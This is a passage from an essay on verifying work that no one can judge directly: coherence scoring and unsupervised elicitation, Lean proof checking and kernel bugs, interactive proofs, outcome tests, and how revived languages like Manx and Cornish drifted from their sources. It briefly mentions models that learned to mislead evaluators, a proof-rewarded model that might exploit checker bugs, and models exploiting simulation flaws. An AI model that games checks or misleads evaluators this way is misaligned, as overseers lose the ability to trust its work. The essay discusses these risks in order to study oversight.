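A bad translation can also score well. Paradise and colleagues point out that if every segment began with a number, a translator that understood only the numbers could get a perfect score. Someone reading the English would soon notice the problem. A consistent mistranslation is harder to detect. If the translator always wrote "walk" for "dive" and "step" for "breath", the conversation between the mother and her calf would be about a walk, but it would still make sense in only one order. A score well above one half is good evidence that the translation isn't pure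 invention, but it doesn't show that the words are right.

The test also doesn't show whether the source is genuine. Parisot's marriage song moves from the chief's arrival to his request, the answer and the presents. A faithful translation would probably pass easily whether or not the song is genuine, because whoever wrote it put the events in a sensible order.

Paradise and colleagues also ask how much a researcher would lose by never interacting with the animals. Suppose recording a conversation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment. Under the assumptions of their mathematical model, a translator chosen from recordings alone, on a quarter of the budget, would with 99% probability have a loss at most about 0.05 higher than the best translator researchers could find with many experiments. If the loss is the shuffle loss, though, the guarantee covers only how well the translator passes the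 shuffle test, and researchers might still need experiments to learn that "walk" should have been "dive".

### Training on coherence

Developers can also use coherence to train a model when nobody can supply the right answers. Jiaxin Wen, who led the earlier study of models that learned to mislead their evaluators, went on to try this. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of claims that nobody has marked true or false, and look for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole. Their score for a set of labels is

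U = α × Σ log P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90%, the sum is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. At 50% each, it is −2.77. α sets how much weight the sum gets relative to contradictions, and usually starts at 50.

A model that has seen a long run of "true" labels will predict another, so calling everything true would get a high score on predictability alone. The second part of the formula discourages this with simple rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules from a task about which of two replies was better, the method almost always gave every comparison the same label.

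There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method, called Internal Coherence Maximization, searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds likelier in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels and choose the one with the highest score.
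4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T).
5. Repeat, gradually lowering T.

The fourth step lets the search recover from a poor start. At first T is 10, and the search keeps 61% of changes that lower the score by 5. Once T has fallen to 1, it keeps less than 1% of them. The search can also revisit claims it has already labelled. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

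They then trained Llama models on the labels and tested the models on new examples. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on external labels.

| Task | Outside labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 |
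| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 |

The outside labels were correct answers, except for the replies, which were each labeled by one human annotator. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they deleted the answers from the file and repeated the work. An earlier method that relied only on logical consistency scored 67, 63 and 53 on the first three tasks, even though its best version was chosen using the answer key.

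The blog task is the most relevant to cases where human judges are not good enough. Five people got only 60% of the pairs right, and the model did much better without help from anyone who was good at the task. But we would not know that the model did better if the bloggers had not stated their gender.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about the same as an assistant trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and programming.

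#### Only what the model already knows

The method did no better than guessing on one task, which Wen and colleagues had designed to be impossible. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't give the model this rule. The search couldn't have found the rule because it uses only the model's own predictions. It can find concepts that the model already represents clearly, which Wen and colleagues call *salient*.

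The model had learned what people mean by a correct sum or a common misconception from an enormous amount of text. It may also have seen some of the questions in training, since the benchmarks are public and outsiders can't inspect Llama's training data to check. New Mutsun is more like the sun poems. A model that has seen only a few pages of the language may not have learned what fluent speakers would accept, but it may have learned very well what a hymn sounds like. Its labels could then separate hymn-like sentences from the rest, and they would be predictable and free of contradictions.

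The method might work on problems that no human can solve if the relevant concept stays the same as the problems get harder. A model that understands what makes an easy proof valid may apply that understanding to a proof too hard for any human. It is less clear that "a good plan" means the same thing for a village and for a civilisation. Wen and colleagues say people would still have to check, perhaps with scalable oversight, that a model understands its instructions as intended.

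Training on coherence also weakens it as evidence. Wen and colleagues compared the model's labels with labels that had the same number of errors, but distributed randomly, and found that the model's labels worked better. They suspect this is because the model's labels, including the mistakes, match how it already represents the task. If so, the remaining mistakes will tend to be consistent with the model's other answers, and a search for contradictions will probably miss them.

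## Proofs, challenges and outcomes that a non-expert can check

A model's answers can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. For some problems, though, a person who could never have found the answer can check it directly. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes 24 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get larger. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no published method would let it recover them from the product within a human lifetime.

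A person can check a model's factors by multiplying them, without trusting the model or knowing how it found them. If the model offered 87 × 99 instead, multiplication would reveal the error at once, however persuasive the model's argument. But few answers come with such a short check. If a model proposes a delivery route through fifty towns, anyone can add up the distance, but the total doesn't show that no shorter route exists. No comparable calculation can show whether a Mutsun sentence is correct.

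### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians leave out steps that other experts can fill in, so a non-expert usually can't check their proofs. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs in which every step is written out. Writing out every step is the hard part. Anthropic points out in *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* that human proofs also rely on centuries of published work, while a formal proof has to start from the small fraction of mathematics that people have already formalised.

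In the proof assistant Lean, someone first writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in a programming language. A person or a model then writes the proof, and a core program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. A proof that the kernel accepts is as good as any other, even if an untrustworthy model wrote it.

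Lean code can fail to prove the theorem it is meant to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells readers to confirm that the code compiles, that Lean processed the file containing the main theorem, and that the proof uses only the standard axioms. Without the axiom check, someone could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. A tool called Comparator automates part of this checking. According to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms, a proof that passes is guaranteed to prove the statement in a separate reference file, but somebody still has to write that file correctly.

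The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, that relied on a kernel bug. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report of it, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A second, separately written checker didn't share the bug. It had a different one, according to the release note from Lean (2026), and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, but a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find such a bug, which is a good reason to run more than one checker.

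### Whether the statement is the right one

Errors in the statement are a much more ordinary problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The real theorem is about positive numbers. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, so the error would show up only when an attempt to prove it failed.

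People often make mistakes when they translate problems into formal statements. For *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts compare formal statements with the problems they were supposed to express. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which uses theorems from undergraduate textbooks. Many people understand these problems well, so the difficulty lies in the translation.

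Models had the same trouble in 2025. One model's versions of problems from the Putnam, a university competition, compiled 62% of the time but had the right meaning only 9% of the time. Chen and colleagues' system did much better. Human evaluators approved 86% of its statements for miniF2F and 69% for ProofNet, so it was roughly as reliable as the people who wrote the benchmarks. Models could also help check statements, but not well enough to replace people. The best of seven judged 85.8% of statements correctly but, judging from its other scores, accepted roughly a third of the unfaithful ones.

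A successful proof is some evidence that the theorem was stated correctly, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. Nobody could prove the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, so someone would eventually go back and look for the zero. But a proof doesn't expose the mistake if the statement is true but too weak. If someone accidentally wrote conditions that no number can meet, such as n < 3 and n > 3, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

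### Two proofs from 2026

The classification of finite simple groups is a list of the building blocks of symmetry, with a proof that the list is complete. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Mathematicians had to rely on one another to accept it, and *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) discusses the role of trust and consensus. That trust was sometimes premature. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the proof still had a gap when mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was complete, and closing the gap took a 1,221-page paper in 2004.

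In October the company Axiom Math released a version of the whole proof in Lean. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

The work exposed many small errors in the published articles and 34 more noteworthy problems. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a key claim in a 1986 proof by Walter was false, and that Axiom repaired the argument with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. So people had missed the false claim for forty years, although the theorem itself turned out to be true.

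Lean couldn't check whether the definitions describe the groups mathematicians have in mind. The file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. According to Xena, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, including those of all 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. In mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proved it.

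That is good evidence against some errors. If a wrong definition had left the largest sporadic group, the Monster, off the list, the theorem would have been false. The same evidence is weaker against a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong, because a longer list is easier to prove complete. Reading 5,600 lines is a big job, but far smaller than reading 15,000 pages, and several people could divide it up.

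The second proof, from OpenAI, shows that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the proof had a Lean version and an informal version of 1,147 pages. The committee began with the Lean version and checked whether its definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

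The committee found that OpenAI's original test theorem proved slightly too little, because it didn't show that the object it described really was Yang–Mills theory (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Similarly, a proof that some four-legged animal exists doesn't show that dogs exist. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the proof, which a kernel also can't detect.

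The committee could do this because its members were competent judges of the statement, even if none of them could have produced the proof. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the problem. If a model invented a new branch of mathematics and proved theorems in it, Lean could check the proofs just as well, but people would have no existing definitions to compare with the model's.

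Non-experts also have to check that a proof is of the claim they care about. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Xena acknowledges that OpenAI hadn't claimed it did, but readers could easily assume so. Even an expert may take a formal proof partly on trust. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that OpenAI's solution to a problem Yuen had worked on in 2016 is correct, and mentions that there is "supposedly a Lean formalization". Running the check may also be difficult. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes.

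### Questions that a prover can't predict

A proof assistant needs the complete proof. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier instead asks a powerful prover, which may be lying, random questions that it can't prepare for. For example, a learner may hear no difference between two recorded consonants that a model can supposedly tell apart. The learner tosses a coin to choose a recording, plays it to the model without a label and asks which one it is. If the recordings are identical, the model can only guess, and it has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the learner can therefore be almost certain that the recordings differ, without hearing how. The difference might just be a hum on one of them, though, so it would be wise to use several recordings of each consonant.

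Random checks are much less useful if they rarely hit the error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference organiser checking a schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements, checking one at random exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. With 100 requirements and one conflict, k random checks miss the conflict with probability 0.99ᵏ. Getting that below 5% takes 299 checks, so the organiser would do better to check all 100 requirements.

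Good questions make a single error show up in many places. Suppose a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the answer is C. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about three million multiplications, while the schoolbook method of computing C takes a billion. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks.

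#### When the verifier makes mistakes

The classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier who never makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces this verifier with a fallible person and works out when questioning a model still gives a guarantee. The guarantee requires a known limit on how often a false claim can pass one check, whatever the model answers, and another on how often the person gets a check wrong. The person must also decide in advance how much evidence is enough, and reject the claim if it fails any check or time runs out. They may ask the model to clarify something, but the answer doesn't count as evidence. This partly avoids a problem with debate and consultancy, where a fluent argument can sway the judge.

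Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person overlooks one in ten of those failures. A false claim then passes one check with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, and passes five with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%. If the model answers adequately for a true claim 99% of the time and the person carries out the check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim passes five checks with probability (0.99 × 0.95)⁵, or about 74%. Ten checks would reduce false acceptances to about 0.3% but would reject nearly half of the true claims.

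People also get tired, and if their total effort is fixed, more checks leave less for each. Splitting a review into small checks therefore helps only if each check is much easier than the whole review. In the matrix example, under assumed difficulty levels, five random checks met the targets, while direct multiplication with the same effort didn't. But small checks can be hard to judge. The paper cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Their judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

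Nobody has measured the human error rates that the guarantee depends on. The paper's simulations used a second model as the verifier on difficult exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The guarantee also covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and it requires each task to have checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Such checks exist for schedules and tables of numbers, but it is hard to think of one for a page of new Mutsun text.

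### Testing a labeller without labels

The No-Data Algorithm applies a similar idea to judges. In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, de Wynter (2026) asks how to tell whether a model can label things correctly, say as good or bad answers, when nobody has any correct labels. The method needs a *rubric*, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria, and assumes that the right label depends only on which criteria an item meets. For each item, it works like this:

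1. The labeller produces a second item that is supposed to be similar to the first, along with a label for it.
2. A verifier picks one of two challenges at random. In one, each part of the original must have a counterpart in the new item that meets the same criteria. In the other, the new item as a whole must give the same pattern of answers on the rubric.
3. If the labeller fails, the item counts as a failure. Otherwise they play another round, up to a fixed number r.

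A labeller that doesn't understand the rubric might prepare an item that passes one challenge, but it can't know which challenge it will get. De Wynter puts its chance of passing r rounds at (1/4)ʳ, which is 1 in 64 for the three rounds in the experiments. That seems optimistic in some cases, because a labeller that could always pass one challenge and never the other would have a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round and a 1 in 8 chance of passing all three. Either way, the chance falls quickly with more rounds.

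The main test used West Frisian, which has about half a million speakers but very little labelled text. Professional translators translated 1,015 prompts and chatbot answers into Frisian, and four native speakers labelled them to provide an answer key. GPT-4.1 acted as both labeller and verifier, with different instructions. It passed the challenges for 86% to 88% of items on a rubric it knew, but for only about 1% on a nearly unrelated rubric it didn't know. A small Qwen model with weak Frisian passed only about 35% even with the right rubric.

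The method clearly separated labellers that could apply the rubric from those that couldn't, which is impressive for a test that doesn't involve looking at the labels. It was less good at showing how often the labels were right. GPT-4.1 passed most of the challenges, but its labels matched the native speakers' only 76% of the time. The same model was both labeller and verifier, so the verifier may have shared some of the labeller's mistakes. The test also depended on some labelled data, because de Wynter first chose the instructions that worked best against known labels.

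For Mutsun, the rubric would be the main obstacle. One Frisian criterion required the answer to be correct and free of syntax errors, and GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on enough Frisian to apply that criterion at least roughly. With Mutsun, a model could apply the same wrong syntax rules to the original and the new item and pass every challenge. De Wynter acknowledges this dependence on the rubric, writing that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure".

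### Trying it and seeing what happens

People can also check a piece of work by using it. Yang and colleagues list several outcomes that can replace human judgement in training, such as a program that runs correctly, a won game or a visible change in a computer system. Someone who can't program can see whether a program has put 1,000 names in alphabetical order without losing any. This fully checks the result for that list, but the program could still fail on another. Ordinary tests, however many are run, could miss a flaw that appears only when somebody types a particular password.

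A drug trial can show whether a drug works even if nobody understands how. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance, and then count how many recover in each group. If 300 of 500 patients recover on the drug and 250 of 500 on the placebo, luck alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 trials. The result would be equally strong evidence if a model had designed the molecule for reasons no chemist could follow.

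People can compare long runs of forecasts with a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. One who says 90% or 50% will average 0.25, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the average score. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can compare two forecasters on the same events, provided there are enough events and their outcomes are known soon.

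#### Slow and irreversible outcomes

Many important outcomes take too long to observe, so researchers measure something that shows up sooner, which may mislead them. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so anyone who checked only that would have called them a success.

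A simulation is quicker too, but a model may learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes. Yang and colleagues warn that when models, tasks and evaluators all adapt to one another, performance measured by independent standards can stagnate or decline while the rewards look good.

Observing the outcome is a worse way to check a plan when the outcome is irreversible, because people may learn that the plan was bad only by carrying it out. Suppose a model designed a mosquito to spread a gene through the wild population. A release would show whether the design was safe, but nobody could take the insects back. A trial on a remote island would be less dangerous but would leave some doubt about what would happen on a continent.

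#### Goals that are hard to specify

Choosing an outcome to measure raises the same difficulty as writing a formal statement. A hospital that asks a model to shorten its waiting list wants to treat patients sooner, but the list would also shrink if a confusing booking system made people give up. The plan would then have failed even though the measurement was accurate. A committee can compare a mathematical statement with agreed definitions, but there is no agreed definition of a well-run hospital, and people often discover what they left out only when they dislike the result.

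If two learners arrange in Mutsun to meet by the river at noon and both turn up, they have communicated, but they may not have used the language correctly. They would also have met if they had used English word order or the wrong word for "river", as long as both had learned the same mistakes. Children who grew up speaking the language would be stronger evidence that it works, but not that Solórsano would have recognised it. A language that works may be enough for a community that mainly wants one to use in daily life, but finding out how close it is to the Mutsun of 1900 would still require a held-out test.

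## How revived languages came to differ from the originals

A revived language differs from the original partly because its first speakers learn it from imperfect books and already speak another language. Nobody can measure how far today's Mutsun has moved from Solórsano's. But linguists can compare the old and new forms of Manx, the Gaelic language of the Isle of Man, because there are recordings of its last traditional speakers, and of Hawaiian, because it still has native speakers. The kinds of change they have found are worth looking for in languages where this comparison is impossible.

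### Patterns from the first language

*Transfer*, in which speakers carry patterns from a language they know well into one they know less well, affected even Hebrew, the most successful revival. Many of the adults who first spoke it at home had grown up with Yiddish. Zuckermann (2012), in *Sleeping beauties awake*, gives several examples of transfer. Israelis ask "What's up?" with *ma nishma*, literally "what's heard?" The words are Hebrew, but the phrase copies Yiddish *vos hert zikh*, and Polish, Russian and Romanian have similar phrases. Israelis pronounce *r* as most Yiddish dialects do, whereas the classical *r* sounded like the Arabic one. Biblical Hebrew put the verb before the subject, but Israelis usually put the subject first, as Yiddish speakers do.

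English has had a similar influence on Kaurna, an Aboriginal language of South Australia whose last native speaker died in the 1920s. Word order in the original language was free, though the verb tended to come last. Today's speakers put the verb between the subject and the object. They also call the sport of cricket *yertabiritti*, the old word for the insect, which makes sense only because English uses one word for both.

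An odd phrase like this is fairly easy to spot. It is harder to notice when a learner's sentences are all acceptable but use some forms too often and others too rarely. *Aavioghey as y Breear*, a study of verbs in revived Manx, calls this *covert transfer*.

Mutsun beginners tend to use pronouns differently from the original speakers. The language has two sets of singular pronouns, one of separate words and one of endings that attach to other words. Harrington's notes contain both, as in *kaan yete saaTe*, "I will toast it later", and *amSi-ka saaTe*, "in order for me to toast". (The capitals stand for separate sounds.) Warner and colleagues found that the attached pronouns were more common, but beginners tend to prefer *kaan* because it works like English "I". A learner who always used *kaan* could write a page that had no clearly ungrammatical sentences but was unlike anything Solórsano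 said.

Counting can expose this. If 80% of the pronouns in the notes were attached, 100 pronouns from someone who spoke the same way would usually include between 72 and 88 attached ones, so a learner or an AI model that produced only 40 would stand out. However, the topic could also affect the number. Warner and colleagues encourage learners to use the attached pronouns unless they want to emphasise the person, but they aren't sure that the separate pronouns were used for emphasis. Learners who follow this advice may get the proportions about right and still put *kaan* in the wrong places.

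Manx speakers traditionally added an ending to a pronoun to mark a contrast. *Eh* means "he", and *eshyn* means "he" as opposed to someone else. Lewin (2021), in *Continuity and hybridity in language revival*, found that some speakers of revived Manx instead say *eh* more loudly, as they would say "he" in English. Others, who know the ending but not quite what it does, use the longer form after "and" in certain clauses where there is no contrast.

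### Avoiding English

Revivers who try to keep English out of a language can also move it away from the original. Traditional Manx speakers had borrowed the English word *back*, and the eighteenth-century translators of the Bible used it for returning to a place. Manx also had the expression *er-ash*, which is related to *ar ais*, the Irish for "back", but meant "flourishing" or "coming to light after being lost". Many revived speakers now use *er-ash* for "back" and don't know the older meanings. A check for English influence would miss this change because the word is Manx, and a dictionary of related languages would seem to support the new meaning.

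Purism of this kind was deliberate. Douglas Fargher, who compiled an influential English–Manx dictionary in 1979, wrote that it had "appalled" him to hear the last native speakers use English versions of Gaelic place names. Lewin also quotes Phil Gawne, a former language officer, who saw it as an advantage that, without native speakers, revivers could make "a general improvement on the grammar which was used by the native speakers" and use Gaelic words such as *corran buigh*, "yellow crescent", for a banana. These changes may well be improvements if the aim is a language that looks less English, but removing native speakers' loanwords makes the language less accurate if the aim is to speak as Manx people spoke.

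Some revivers have even invented constructions that seem especially Gaelic. Traditional speakers usually expressed "I hope" with an ordinary verb, *treishteil*. Many speakers now say *s'treisht lhiam*, literally "is hope with me", which is unattested in Traditional Manx. Lewin points out that no Gaelic language commonly expresses hope this way.

Expert knowledge can also mislead. By the eighteenth century, Manx speakers put a *g-* before verbal nouns that began with a vowel, even in constructions that historically lacked it. Lewin thinks leaving it out had probably become ungrammatical. Robert Thomson, a professional scholar of Gaelic languages, sometimes left it out anyway, probably because he knew the older rule. Similarly, *Aavioghey as y Breear* suggests that some older speakers avoid *ren mee jannoo*, literally "I did do", because they think it is redundant, although it occurs in earlier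 Manx.

The Mutsun project also avoids some Spanish loanwords. Its members say *hottoh* for "shoes" rather than *sapaatu*, which the old sources record, but they keep *hileSa*, from Spanish *iglesia*, for "church". They know the sources have *sapaatu*, so anyone who later wants a closer match can restore it.

Revivers of Cornish have had to rely heavily on related languages, because the surviving texts are mostly religious and leave out much of everyday life. Cornish had no earlier word for "telephone", so revivers use *pellgowser*, "far-speaker", which has the same structure as Breton *pellgomzer*. But they also use *devnydhya* for "to use", like Welsh *defnyddio*, where older writers had *usya*, from English. Welsh and Breton can show what form a Cornish word might have taken, but speakers may have used a different word, as with the Delaware word for "dog".

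### Lost variety and mistakes in books

Learners often make a language more regular by using one form where native speakers chose among several. *Tutu's Hawaiian and the Emergence of a Neo-Hawaiian Language* (NeSmith, 2002) lists eight patterns that native speakers of Hawaiian use for past or completed events. People who learned the language at school consistently use one of them, *ua* followed by the verb. *He ʻŌlelo na nā Mākuahine ʻElua* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that the meaning of *ua* has also shifted. Among speakers who grew up with Hawaiian before the revival, it worked much like English "has eaten", but for newer speakers it works like "ate". A test that checked only whether learners could form a sentence with *ua* would miss both changes.

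People sometimes ask for this regularity. *Revivalistics Is Not Documentary Linguistics* (Zuckermann, 2021) mentions an Aboriginal woman who wanted each word of her language to have only one meaning. That would make a dictionary easier to use, but many words in ordinary languages have several meanings.

Learners can also combine two correct patterns into one that nobody used. Manx speakers could express "only" with a negative verb and *agh*, "but". They also often moved the most important part of a sentence to the front, much as English speakers do in "It was John who came". Some speakers of revived Manx do both at once, but Lewin knows of no traditional example. The lack of examples in the surviving record is fairly good evidence that traditional speakers didn't combine the patterns, because both were available and the second was very common.

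Other mistakes come from books. In *maynrey*, "happy", the letters *ay* stood for a long *e*, but many speakers of revived Manx say a long *a*. Lewin traces this to a pronouncing dictionary that J. J. Kneen published in 1938. The traditional phrase for meeting a woman put *quail*, "to meet", directly before the noun, but several reference works told learners to add a possessive, producing *ny quail ben*, roughly "in her meeting a woman". No other preposition of this type in Manx, Irish or Scottish Gaelic works that way, yet books repeated the rule from the 1930s to the 2000s. Some speakers follow it, others use the traditional form, and a few have invented mixtures of the two.

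### The dispute over Cornish

Manx revivalists could visit elderly speakers and copy their pronunciation, but Cornish lost its traditional speakers around 1800, long before anyone could record sound. This difference in timing left the two communities with different worries about how to reconstruct a spoken language, as *Cornish and Manx* (2024) points out, and in Cornwall these worries led to a long dispute.

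Henry Jenner began the modern revival of Cornish with a handbook in 1904. He based it on Late Cornish, the language of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so that learners would start roughly where the last speakers had stopped. Robert Morton Nance preferred the medieval plays and poems, which offered far more text and a fuller grammar. In *Cornish for All* (1929) he set out a regular, largely medieval spelling, which became known as Unified Cornish. People used much later evidence to help them pronounce it.

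In 1986 Ken George, an oceanographer who had taken up Cornish linguistics, argued that this mixture had given learners the wrong sounds. To reconstruct the pronunciation of about 1500, he used a computer to count how scribes had spelled each sound, studied which words poets rhymed, and compared Cornish words with their Welsh and Breton relatives. He then designed a spelling system, Kernewek Kemmyn ("Common Cornish"), that let readers work out a word's sound from its letters. The Cornish Language Board adopted it in 1987.

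Nicholas Williams, a Celtic scholar in Dublin, attacked this system in *Cornish Today* (1995). One of his main disagreements with George was about vowel length. George thought that Cornish in 1500 still had three lengths: long, half-long and short, with half-long vowels in the stressed syllable of longer words. Williams thought that the half-long vowels had become short before the surviving texts were written, which left only two lengths.

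Williams pointed to spellings such as *byw*, "alive", and *bewnans*, "life", which share a root. The *e* also appears in the title of a 1504 play, *Beunans Meriasek*, "The Life of Meriasek". Scribes might have switched from *y* to *e* because the vowel had shortened in the longer word and its sound had changed as a result. George spelled the longer word *bywnans*, which hid the difference. George and Paul Dunbar published a reply in 1997 defending the reconstruction.

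A half-long vowel could also have changed its sound, so a single *e* is only weak evidence that the vowel was short. Suppose scribes wrote *e* in such a word 70% of the time if the vowel was short and 60% of the time if it was half-long. One *e* would then multiply the odds of a short vowel by only 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2. Twenty words spelled this way would multiply them by about 22 if the spellings were independent. But scribes learned to spell from one another, and many had learned to write English, so a shared habit could account for much of the pattern.

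The other sources had their own weaknesses. A rhyme shows that two vowels sounded similar enough for a poet to rhyme them, but not their length or exact sound. Welsh and Breton could show what Cornish had inherited, but not when Cornish speakers had changed it. Edward Lhuyd, a Welsh scholar, wrote down the speech of Cornish speakers in a phonetic alphabet around 1700. His notes are invaluable, but he made them two centuries too late for George's purpose, and his Welsh may have affected how he heard some sounds. A fluent speaker from 1500 could have settled the question of length in a few minutes.

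Evidence did settle some smaller points. For example, George dropped two consonants, which he wrote *tj* and *dj*, after critics challenged them.

The revivers also disagreed about which century's Cornish to revive. Richard Gendall, like Jenner, favoured Late Cornish. Williams favoured the Cornish of the sixteenth century, which had left verse and also prose, including a long set of sermons that John Tregear had translated. No discovery could have settled this disagreement, because even a perfect recording from 1500 would not have shown whether people today should speak that way.

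By the 2000s, groups in Cornwall were using several spellings, which was awkward for schools and sign-makers. A commission of linguists from outside Cornwall reviewed the options, and in 2008 the main groups agreed on a compromise, the Standard Written Form. It allows either *kath* or *cath* for "cat". People who prefer Late Cornish can also write *pedn* instead of *penn* for "head", because later speakers put a *d* before the *n*. The official outline by Albert Bock and Benjamin Bruch lists separate pronunciations for people who follow different periods of Cornish.

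The compromise was a sensible answer to a practical problem, but it did not resolve the question of the half-long vowels. The agreement is evidence of what the negotiators could all accept, but not of how Cornish sounded in 1500. Even this agreement was incomplete, and Williams and others soon proposed a different standard. According to Lewin, many Manx revivalists regard the Cornish conflict as a cautionary tale.

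### Revived Manx beside the recordings

Lewin compared published writing and recorded interviews in revived Manx with what we know of the traditional language. His examples show the kinds of difference well, but he doesn't give their frequencies. He judged, partly from two decades in the community, that the features were reasonably common, or at least typical of wider trends. Researchers could now add measurements, for example by analysing recordings of new speakers instrumentally, as *Aspects of the historical phonology of Manx* does for the last traditional speakers.

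Some features survived surprisingly well. Traditional Manx speakers, for example, often put a light extra consonant before the final sound of certain words. Manx spelling has never shown this, so learners couldn't have found it in ordinary books. Many revived speakers do it anyway, because revivalists picked it up during a few years of contact with the last native speakers in the mid-twentieth century and passed it on. They may have exaggerated it a little, as semi-speakers do with sounds that seem authentic.

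But the last speakers weren't a perfect standard either. Ned Maddrell, who died in 1974, is usually called the last native speaker of Manx, but some linguists class him as a semi-speaker. His generation sometimes dropped *r* at the end of a syllable, as English speakers on the island did, and speakers of revived Manx do so very often. Lewin's *Grammatical gender in Manx* cites a finding that the last recorded speakers had lost grammatical gender almost completely. A learner who follows the eighteenth-century Bible and gets every gender right will therefore sound less like the recordings. Whether that is more accurate depends on which Manx the learner is trying to speak.

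*Aavioghey as y Breear* has more systematic evidence, though it compares speakers of revived Manx with one another and not with the recordings. The study covers 15 people in three groups: teachers, young adults who had attended a Manx-language school, and young adults who had learned Manx through English. Each talked with the researcher and translated sentences aloud. Manx speakers can form the future by putting an ending on the verb or by using a separate helping verb, as English speakers do with "will".

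In conversation, nobody used the ending with a regular verb. The teachers plainly knew it, though, because they used it with most regular verbs in the translation task. The young people from the Manx-language school showed the opposite pattern with *goll dy*, the equivalent of English "going to". It made up almost a third of their futures with a helping verb in conversation, but none in translation. The construction was rare in earlier Manx, and the pupils' teachers hardly used it, so English is the most likely source.

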